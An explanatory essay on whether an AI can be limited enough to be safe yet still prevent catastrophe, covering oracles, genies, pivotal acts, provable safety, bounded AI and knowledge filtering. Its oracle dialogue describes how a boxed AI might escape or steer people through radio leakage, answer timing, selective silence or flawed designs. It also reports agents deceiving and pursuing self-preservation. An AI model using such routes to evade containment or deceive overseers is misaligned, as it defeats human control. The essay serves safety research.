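# Relevant Limited AI: Can an AI Be Safely Limited Yet Powerful Enough to Matter?

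## What a relevant limited AI would have to be

A relevant limited AI is a hypothetical AI that is restricted enough to be much safer than an unrestricted one, but still able to do something that prevents a catastrophe. Whether anyone can describe such a system is an open problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed the problem around 2015 in *Relevant limited AI*, a short page on Arbital, a wiki he had helped to design.

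A limited AI is one whose builders deliberately restrict its outputs, knowledge, abilities or goals to make it safer. A relevant AI is one that can change whether humanity survives the development of advanced AI, which is a much higher standard than being useful. A program that found new antibiotics would be useful, but it would leave the danger from advanced AI unchanged.

The two requirements are hard to meet together. In drafts preserved on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky writes that many proposals for safe AI restrict the system so severely that nothing it may still do looks likely to avert the larger danger. His example is an AI that may only give yes-or-no answers about mathematical facts. He adds that proposals ambitious enough to matter face the usual safety problems again, especially if the AI has to act in the real world, where people can't foresee all its options and so have to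 trust it more or less completely.

Arbital was an attempt at a successor to Wikipedia. Its co-founder Alexei Andreev recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that he and Yudkowsky started work in January 2015 and opened a private test version to MIRI at the end of that year. For a long while, he says, Yudkowsky was the only person seriously using it. The project ended in 2017, and in February 2025 the LessWrong team moved the public pages to its own site, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. The page on relevant limited AI is unfinished. Under the heading "Additional difficulties" Yudkowsky left only a reminder to write up later everything that goes wrong when somebody eagerly announces that we just need AI that does X. He never did, so objections to particular proposals have to come from the neighbouring pages and from later arguments.

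### The larger dilemma

A limited AI has to be relevant to the "value achievement dilemma". In Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, Yudkowsky uses the name for the question of how life that began on Earth can achieve an acceptable share of the good it is capable of, by AI or any other means. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested that such life has two stable states, extinction and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human), and that civilisation will sooner or later end up in one of them. A sufficiently advanced mind would also tend to keep the goals it started with. If that is right, a superintelligence with bad goals is about as permanent as extinction.

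Besides AI with good goals, Yudkowsky mentions artificially increasing the intelligence of humans, who would then solve the alignment problem, meaning the problem of building AI that it is a good idea to run. He says any alternative must be truly easier or safer than the easiest version of the alignment problem that would make a decisive difference, and its success must open a clear path to victory. An early draft of the page, also on LessWrong, describes a candidate that falls short on the second requirement, an AI that can invent nanotechnology but is not allowed to model other minds. It could heal the sick and feed the hungry, but it might be unable to work out which people were building a dangerous AI, and so unable to stop them.

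Yudkowsky argues that humanity can't rely on building only limited AIs, because it lacks the coordination to choose one kind of AI and stick to it indefinitely. A limited AI that leaves everyone else free to build unlimited ones does not delay their arrival.

One commenter on Arbital told Yudkowsky that his bar was too low. A safe AI that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work may be useful, but others will deploy the cheaper system unless very good coordination stops them. The commenter therefore wanted safe systems that could acquire resources, produce things and influence politics nearly as effectively as any unsafe system made with the same technology. Yudkowsky conceded that the definition depends on how fast AI develops and said he would need to note this.

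A project that leaps far ahead of the rest in a short time might use a slow and expensive safe AI once, decisively, before it has any rivals. But if many projects advance together over years, an AI with a tenfold handicap falls further behind every month. One commenter argued that a sudden leap may therefore be the favorable assumption for limited AI, though people who worry about AI usually treat it as the pessimistic one.

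### Sovereigns, tasks and oracles

Much of the hope for safely limiting an AI rests on giving it small tasks. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a genie. Its opposite is a sovereign, an AGI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. An oracle is a task-directed AGI whose only task is to answer questions, possibly from a restricted list. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* points out that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could still have a deep impact on the world through its answers alone, so its goals matter as much as those of any other AI.

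A task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign for four reasons. It can check with its users before and during the job, assuming it notices that something is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The job takes up a limited region of space and time and then ends, provided that the AI's preferences don't keep rewarding further effort. Finally, explaining one job may be simpler than explaining everything that people value. A complete account of right and wrong is probably harder to give an AI than an instruction to cure cancer without killing the patients, though that is hard too.

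Each of these advantages is conditional, and Yudkowsky thinks the switch from sovereigns to tasks might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He advises people to think about sovereigns first, list everything that could go wrong, and only then ask which items become easier for a task-directed system. He suspects that starting with tasks leads people to dismiss problems before they have noticed them.

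*Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains that limits on ability are also harder to impose than they look. They are attractive because builders can leave out a dangerous search altogether, instead of running it and hoping for a harmless answer. But more power helps with almost any goal, so an AI has reasons to seek it in many places, and the builders would have to suppress that tendency in every one. Abilities in a particular field also often come from more general machinery. An AI that learned to predict engines with a general-purpose learning method may be able to use the same method to predict people, and there may be no separate part for predicting people that the builders could remove.

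A task-directed AGI has a disadvantage that sovereigns mostly lack, which is that its users are continually tempted to misuse it. The makers of a sovereign face that temptation chiefly while they are building it, when they may not yet have any special power. The users of a task-directed AGI have that power for as long as they give it orders, and they can abuse it even if the AI never malfunctions. Yudkowsky calls this moral hazard, and his example elsewhere on Arbital is owners who declare themselves God-Emperor.

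Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, doubted that limiting an AI to tasks makes it much safer, and he argued this with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital. He proposed starting with a genie that is safe because it consults a person at every important step, then building a near-copy that consults the person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have said. The copy should fail catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the original would have failed too. The original needs human attention for every medium-term and long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Christiano also expected most prediction errors to be regrettable but ordinary, because an AI can predict that its user would not order their own death without grasping the finer points of human values.

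Yudkowsky thought this assumed away the hard part. An AI that looks for plans people would approve may find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake, and its prediction of their approval would still be accurate. He thought it was plausibly far easier to get a cautious genie to make a burrito than to get an AI to predict what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making. He also thought it more likely than not that building a sovereign, and knowing you had built one, would be a lot harder than doing the same for a genie. Neither of them had anything to test this on at the time. Their central disagreement is over whether an AI's mistakes in predicting people stay small when it uses those predictions to choose its plans.

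### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's measure of relevance is the pivotal act, which LessWrong defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, the term refers to events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, but researchers repeatedly found that they had no precise way to talk about winning moves in particular. By late 2021 they had restricted the word to good outcomes and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones.

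Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. He imagines a researcher who applies for AI safety money to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher argues that unemployment could slow growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Even if every step is right, the paper would be one small contribution among a great many. Improving mathematics as a way to make AI safe has the same weakness. An AI that let a team of researchers think thousands of times faster would be different, because the world would otherwise have no such researchers.

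*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) criticizes the use of "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

The same idea appears on LessWrong as a card game. The deck has a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards. The dealer keeps dealing until a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a bad one), or a card that stops the game turns up. A joker that prevents any ace from being drawn would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1% hardly counts. Chess programs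 and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and drawing any number of them leaves the aces in the deck.

Critics of the concept have their strongest case with the card worth one percentage point. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic objected that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and leads people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence, and hardly ever with one grand intervention. A defender of the term replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from there to a good future without major deliberate steps. That reply depends on its premise about the default. Someone on LessWrong also conceded that nobody would need the category if there were solid figures for the effect of each action. Twenty cards worth one point each would then be as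 good as one card worth twenty. This matters considerably for limited AI, because modest contributions are the easiest kind for a heavily restricted system to make.

Yudkowsky uses the narrow sense and derives the central question for limited AI from it. He asks which pivotal act would make an AI "a whole lot safer to build" if the AI did only "that thing and not some other things". Safety is trivial without the pivotal act. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The question is hard because most interesting achievements seem to need general intelligence, and most interesting goals are very difficult to specify safely.

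### Three routes to a solution

In Arbital's *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky describes three forms an answer could take. Each starts with a task that would make great progress on the value achievement dilemma, but they differ in what makes the task suitable for a limited AI.

The task might have an end state that is exceptionally easy to specify with a utility function, the numerical score that an AI tries to raise. Vague goals allow perverse solutions. An AI asked to make people happy might fill the universe with the smallest objects capable of happiness, or manipulate its programmers into reporting success. A precise goal rules out some of these solutions but doesn't control how the AI reaches it, so Yudkowsky adds the condition that someone must separately have a reliable way to build low-impact AI, which does its job with as few side effects as possible. Painting one car pink is a suitably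 clear task, since anyone can see when it is finished, but an equally clear task that would also change humanity's prospects is still missing.

Another possibility is a task that a "known-algorithm non-self-improving agent" could carry out. The builders of such an AI understand all its component algorithms, and it does not rewrite itself, so they would not have to keep its goals intact through self-modification. They would still need a trustworthy way to build it. One example would be a program made entirely of parts its engineers understood, which worked out how to make human researchers much more intelligent. Today's large language models do not qualify, because their internal algorithms come out of training and researchers understand them only in part.

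The remaining route is to restrict the AI's options so drastically that it is cognitively containable, meaning that it has no kinds of options that humans have failed to foresee. The few options left must still include a trustworthy answer, one that people could not have found without the AI, to some challenge whose solution resolves the larger dilemma. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that may reply only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which people can then examine themselves. Such a genie could still be very valuable despite this severe limit, although it would also choose which evidence people saw. Every further restriction makes containment more believable but leaves fewer answers worth having. Yudkowsky's own test case, an oracle that reveals only whether it has found a valid proof of a given theorem, is almost as restricted as a working system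 can be.

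## Limiting the output: an oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky calls this device the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, after ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. He arrives at it in an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways such an AI could do harm. Each time, Alice restricts the AI further.

### From questions to a single bit

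Alice begins by assuming that an AI that only answers questions is obviously safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can make it want only to answer questions, a goal that is hard to define formally. He adds that an AI that could act and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while, whereas it is much harder to make the world safer with answers alone. People could ask the oracle how to build such an AI, or "genie", but an oracle that writes a genie's code is no easier to make safe than the genie itself. Bob says that switching to an oracle isn't worth it if the oracle is only 0.01% safer.

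Alice then supposes that the AI's goals do go wrong, and tries to make sure it can't act on them. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob notes that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, and that people aren't clever enough to foresee everything a much greater intelligence might try. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate whoever reads the answers. She decides not to tell it about humans, but he says it could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits. It could then send information through the timing of its answers, so she controls that as well.

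Bob wonders what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past advanced AI. One bit is enough to answer that, but the answer is useful only if the AI is honest, and limiting it to one bit doesn't make it honest. Alice thinks the AI would have no reason to lie, since it can't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob insists that it can, and that any answer might therefore steer the future towards a hostile AI.

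Alice's last proposal removes the need to trust the AI. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the ZF axioms. The proof goes to a simple verifier, which outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the apparatus. Nobody sees the proof, so the AI can't hide a message in it. If the verifier works, the AI also can't obtain a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, whatever its goals are. A 0 is much less informative, because the AI may have failed to find a proof, or found one and withheld it. Bob grants that "this complete system might actually work", but tells Alice that it is useless.

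### Why Bob calls it useless

Alice proposes asking the oracle whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the oracle could advance mathematics in general beyond what humans could do in two hundred years. Bob replies that the oracle would be only one of many inputs to mathematics, which is itself only one of many inputs to alignment research, so even a big contribution to mathematics may barely change humanity's chances. The oracle would not be a pivotal act, one that decisively improves those chances. Yudkowsky did allow that somebody might think of a spectacularly clever use for the oracle, and said that MIRI would then make it a research priority.

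Bob also objects that MIRI's researchers have basically never known exactly which theorem they wanted while being unsure whether it was true, except for perhaps seven days at a time. If they had owned the oracle from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. This is one institute's experience from the mid-2010s, and other kinds of safety research might have more use for a prover. But a better prover wouldn't resolve Bob's objection, since even a perfect one can't start until somebody has written down a statement.

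Alice therefore asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too. It might outline a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors and trust them to keep its goals. This makes Bob very worried again. The outline could contain a subtle flaw in how the agent makes decisions, such as a weakness for blackmail, which the oracle could later exploit. The design could be a trap even if every theorem about it were true. By letting the AI choose the theorems, Alice has given it back many ways to influence future AI.

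### What a chain of single bits can find

Bob treats a yes-or-no answer as useful only to someone who wants to know whether one particular statement is true. Complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, suggests that the oracle is more useful than that. Aaronson points out that his genie could give hints of "hotter" or "colder" instead of revealing where the evidence is, with more or less the same result. This works by binary search, where each hint halves the region left to search. Neither he nor Yudkowsky applies this to the provability oracle, but the calculation is short.

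People can use the oracle to factor a 2,048-bit number N, the product of two different primes, by seeing only the verifier's output and never a proof. The smaller prime, p, is less than the square root of N, and so less than 2^1024. They first ask the oracle to prove that N has a prime factor no greater than 2^1023. If the verifier outputs 1, p is in the lower half of the range. If it outputs 0, they ask for a proof that N has no prime factor that small. Exactly one of these statements is true, and anyone who knows both primes can give a fairly short proof of it. Each question, asked both ways if necessary, halves the range. After about 1,024 questions only one candidate is left, and people can check it by dividing N by it.

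About a thousand bits have left the box, but the AI chose none of them, because N determines every correct answer. The AI can only choose whether to refuse, and people would notice two zeros in a row. The danger therefore depends on how many different outcomes the AI can bring about by choosing when to answer, and the number of bits is a poor measure of that.

So the oracle could still have a large effect. RSA, one of the most widely used cryptographic systems, is secure only as long as nobody can factor numbers like N, and Alice's box could break it one bit at a time. But breaking RSA would not make anyone safer from advanced AI. Something similar may already have begun. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat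 to the public.

The factoring example is safe because there is only one right answer. Suppose instead that people want a computer program that meets some specification, and a million different programs would do. They ask the oracle to prove that some valid program begins with the bit 0. If the AI prefers a program that begins with 1, it stays silent. People can't tell this from honest failure, since a proof that no valid program begins with 0 might be far too long for any AI to find. They move on to 1, get their proof, and ask about the next bit. An AI that knew all the valid programs could steer people to the one it preferred just by staying silent, a choice worth about 20 bits. People could make the answer unique again by insisting on the alphabetically first valid program, but the oracle would then have to prove that every earlier program fails.

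Most things people would want from a powerful AI have many acceptable versions, so making the oracle more useful tends to make it less confined. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz worried about relying on human judges, because a plan to solve climate change can sound good to people without working. He suspected that an adversarial oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia. A formal verifier is much harder to fool than a person, but it checks only what somebody has written into the specification. An AI with a million valid programs to choose from may pick one that is harmful in a way the specification doesn't cover.

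### Proofs of safety

The best reply to Bob is that Alice's oracle would now have many theorems worth proving, namely that particular machines and programs are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a falsehood, and cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs even if no one knows whether the system is aligned.

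Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Special hardware would run nothing else. If a terrorist wanted to release an engineered virus, for instance, neither DNA synthesis machines nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping, and expect AI to do most of the rest.

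An AI that writes the code has much more freedom than Alice's oracle because it can choose among valid programs, as in the example with a million of them. A strict provability oracle could only certify code that came from somewhere else, but that would still be valuable. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, yet security flaws keep turning up in basic software.

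Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned such proposals into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may provide a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

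Safety then depends on getting the specification and the world model right. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, an AI can be validly proven to satisfy it and still cause that harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning a range of them. Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier problems. The world model can also be wrong. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

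Progress in proving theorems has made this difficulty more prominent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well-formed but often don't mean what the original meant, so verification based on them can give false assurance. The same problem arises in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that researchers had used an AI model to weaken a digital signature scheme called HAWK and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. A machine-checked proof can help with the subtler AES result, but human experts often still have to make sure that the theorem is the right one.

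The largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a formal specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had not funded a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

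By May 2026 the programme had a new director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into a broader set of tools for formal verification, because general AI was advancing faster than expected. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, is a good precedent for that choice because it withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

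This work weakens Bob's complaint that there is nothing to ask, because engineers would like plenty of theorems proved about operating systems, firewalls and power grids. But secure infrastructure is again one contribution among many. The plan might count as a pivotal act only if all powerful hardware blocked unproven software, and that would require a worldwide agreement, which no theorem prover can supply.

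### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

Alice's example became real on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

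The check was much like the one in the dialogue. People had fixed the theorem in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities had to confirm that this statement was right, that Alpöge's code compiled, that it proved exactly this statement, and that the proof was valid. They ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

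Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof fills about 62 gigabytes and that the fastest checker took three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so they wouldn't reassure anyone who suspected Claude of cheating. But dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same result. Alice was right that people don't have to trust the prover for theorems they have already stated precisely.

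Strictly speaking, her question is still open, because she asked whether ZF proves the hypothesis, and Lean's logic is stronger than ZF. This difference doesn't affect Bob's argument.

Bob's prediction has held up well so far. He said that an oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, and a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters expected one around 2035. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had thought humans and AI might prove it together by 2050. The proof was the latest of many such results. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September, and hundreds of further solutions from OpenAI in October. Mathematics has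 grown enormously in a few months, but none of the famous results shows how to build a safe AI. A few weeks is too short to rule out indirect benefits, though Bob never denied that there would be some.

Mathematicians' later work suggests that Alice's oracle would have been even less useful to them than the real proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read all 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge himself called it "slop". De Toffoli and Duede object that proofs ought to give people understanding, and that proofs like this one don't. But by the end of November a team at Anthropic had cut the code to about 300,000 lines, others had written readable accounts of the argument, and a company called Axiom had extended the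 method to related problems. All of them needed the proof itself, which Alice's thermite would have destroyed, leaving them only the oracle's output of 1.

The episode can't show whether an AI confined like Alice's oracle would be safe, or could have found the proof, because nobody confined the AI involved. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) describes it as an unreleased version of the general-purpose Claude chatbot. Alpöge had been working with it for months. By his account, he steered it towards the right setting for the argument, and near the end it far outpaced him with ideas of its own. Alice had given up this kind of long, two-way conversation several steps before she reached her final design.

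Yudkowsky himself saw the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning. He called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further.

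## Limiting the task or the knowledge

The theorem-proving oracle is safe because it can do almost nothing. A more ambitious approach lets an AI be extremely powerful in one area but keeps it weak in areas where it could do harm.

### The genie that uploads researchers

Yudkowsky's most developed example on Arbital is a genie that can build molecular nanotechnology, machines that work at the scale of single molecules, but can't model human minds in much detail. This limit should make it much worse at manipulating people. Its users order a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible, and the genie has to design it without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The users then upload fifty researchers, copying their brains into software, and run the copies 10,000 times faster than normal.

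Each researcher would live through a year in about 53 minutes and ten years in under nine hours. In one calendar year, the fifty of them would do 500,000 researcher-years of thinking. But the outside world would not speed up, so an hour-long experiment in an ordinary laboratory would feel to them like almost fourteen months. They would therefore gain most on problems people can solve by thought alone.

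Uploading the researchers would not save the world by itself, since they would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. Yudkowsky calls the upload pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. Fifty researchers who would otherwise be racing everyone else at the same speed could have centuries to check their work before any rival finished.

But the example assumes a very powerful AI from the start. In 2022 Yudkowsky himself gave an AI authorised to build nanotechnology as an example of a system that people must align correctly on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. The hope is only that the genie, though still very powerful, is easier to control because it lacks one particular ability.

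Even that one limit may conflict with the job. To simulate a brain accurately, the genie has to know which details of a neuron affect what a person thinks and which it can leave out, and it isn't allowed to find out by simulating a person. Nobody knows whether it could learn enough from small pieces of brain tissue and still be unable to predict anybody's behaviour.

### Bounded AI

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz turns the same hope into a general proposal. A bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen field, and even there those effects are limited enough to prevent great damage. The larger its possible effects, the surer people must be that they can interrupt it in time.

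Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for every ability an AI could have. Some combinations of abilities are enough to provide much of the benefit hoped for from superintelligence. Stronger combinations would also let an AI do unlimited damage that nobody could interrupt. The region in between is the "Goldilocks Zone". AIs in this zone would be very good at some things and rather poor at others. The proposal rests on the conjecture that such AIs could safely deliver the key benefits of superintelligence. Mateusz thinks this is probably technically achievable, but lists the zone's size, stability and very existence as open questions.

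One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids (miniature organs grown from cells). It must understand the scientific literature, use search tools, turn what it reads into a computer search for promising molecules, design experiments, and correct faults while the experiments run. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, or know enough computer engineering to copy itself or escape. A person or a non-AI system would also check every experiment for safety before the assistant carried it out. Mateusz points out that drug research doesn't require knowledge of politics or society. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, already brings important benefits to biology and won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

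Such an assistant could do a lot of good, but it would not be relevant. The obvious way to make a bounded AI relevant is to have it do alignment research, but Mateusz excludes that whole field. People can bound an AI's effects only in a field they understand well, and they still understand alignment very poorly. A bounded AI might do parts of the research, as long as people could reliably check the results.

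Mateusz hopes for an indirect effect instead. If bounded AI proved nearly as profitable as the usual kind, companies might stop racing to build AGI. A commenter replied that convincing the leading companies would not be enough, because many others will soon be able to build powerful AI too, so work on bounded systems should aim at a pivotal act. A pivotal act would require a much more powerful AI than the laboratory assistant.

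### Scientist AI

Builders could also leave an AI's abilities alone and limit what it tries to do. They might want it to attempt only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation, or to avoid plans with large side effects. Yudkowsky describes both ideas as hybrids of limitation and alignment, since they depend on the AI's goals as well as its abilities.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building an AI system that isn't an agent. An agent plans, acts and pursues goals on its own, and experiments have already shown that AI agents may deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. The proposed system, called "Scientist AI", would help human researchers make faster progress, including in AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail against the agents that other people build anyway.

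The idea resembles "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012. A tool AI works out which action would best achieve a given goal and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it. Mateusz summarises the main objections. Agents are more useful in many fields, so people have an incentive to turn their tools into agents, and the definition of a tool is vague enough to let them do so while claiming to follow the rules. A sufficiently capable AI may also find that behaving more like an agent helps it finish its task. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids the incentive problem, since it works alongside agents and doesn't have to compete with them.

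Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop this kind of AI. By July 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a non-agentic AI that watches other models and blocks them when necessary, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million dollars in September to speed up the work. The system was still under construction in November, when Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as a future guardrail for other systems.

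A guardrail protects people only from the agents it monitors. A developer who doesn't install it can still build something catastrophic, so nearly every developer would have to use it for it to be decisive. As a research assistant, Scientist AI has the same problem as the theorem prover. Its results would be one input among many unless they solved the alignment problem or came very close.

### Red cars and blue cars

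All these proposals assume that an AI can have one ability without another. Yudkowsky objects on Arbital that an AGI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes that its builders could set at different levels. An AI that simply chooses the action with the best expected result also has no "drive" or "emotion" to remove, though he mentions people who want to limit an AGI's ambitions that way. Builders need a good picture of the processes inside the AI before they can know which limits are easy to impose.

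In 2022 he made this point more strongly, arguing that the methods training finds most easily for problems we want an AI to solve will also work on problems we would rather it didn't solve. His example was that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method for driving red cars also works on blue cars.

This is convincing for cars because their colour makes no difference to how they drive, but it doesn't show which other abilities are as closely related. A self-driving system can't write a persuasive letter, for example, and its makers can improve its driving for years without changing that. But some of Mateusz's examples do seem to involve abilities as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones. One is a software engineer that must be able to write good code but unable to plant vulnerabilities in it, even though anyone who knows how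 to avoid a vulnerability knows most of what is needed to create one.

Scientific research is harder to classify. One participant in a LessWrong discussion hoped that the first AIs able to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at taking over the world. He argued that evolution has shaped humans very strongly to pursue goals, so an AI might beat us at many intellectual tasks while being much less of an agent than we are. Another commenter answered with the example of an AI that has to found a billion-dollar company. In this example, the AI might succeed just by trading shares very well. But if it has to make a real product in an industry full of competitors, it must learn to outwit them, and could then easily realise that it can outwit people in general. Neither commenter could say how hard a task has to be before this happens.

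### Removing knowledge

There is now good evidence that builders can keep a model ignorant of a topic. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the suspicious documents to a trained classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

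The researchers then tested the models on relevant but fairly harmless facts, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing topic, over ten times as much as models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing knowledge explains this resistance, and argue that removing information can't by itself guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly.

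Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

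The effect became stronger as the models grew, which is encouraging for limiting larger ones. But 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Filters also have to be very thorough. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents.

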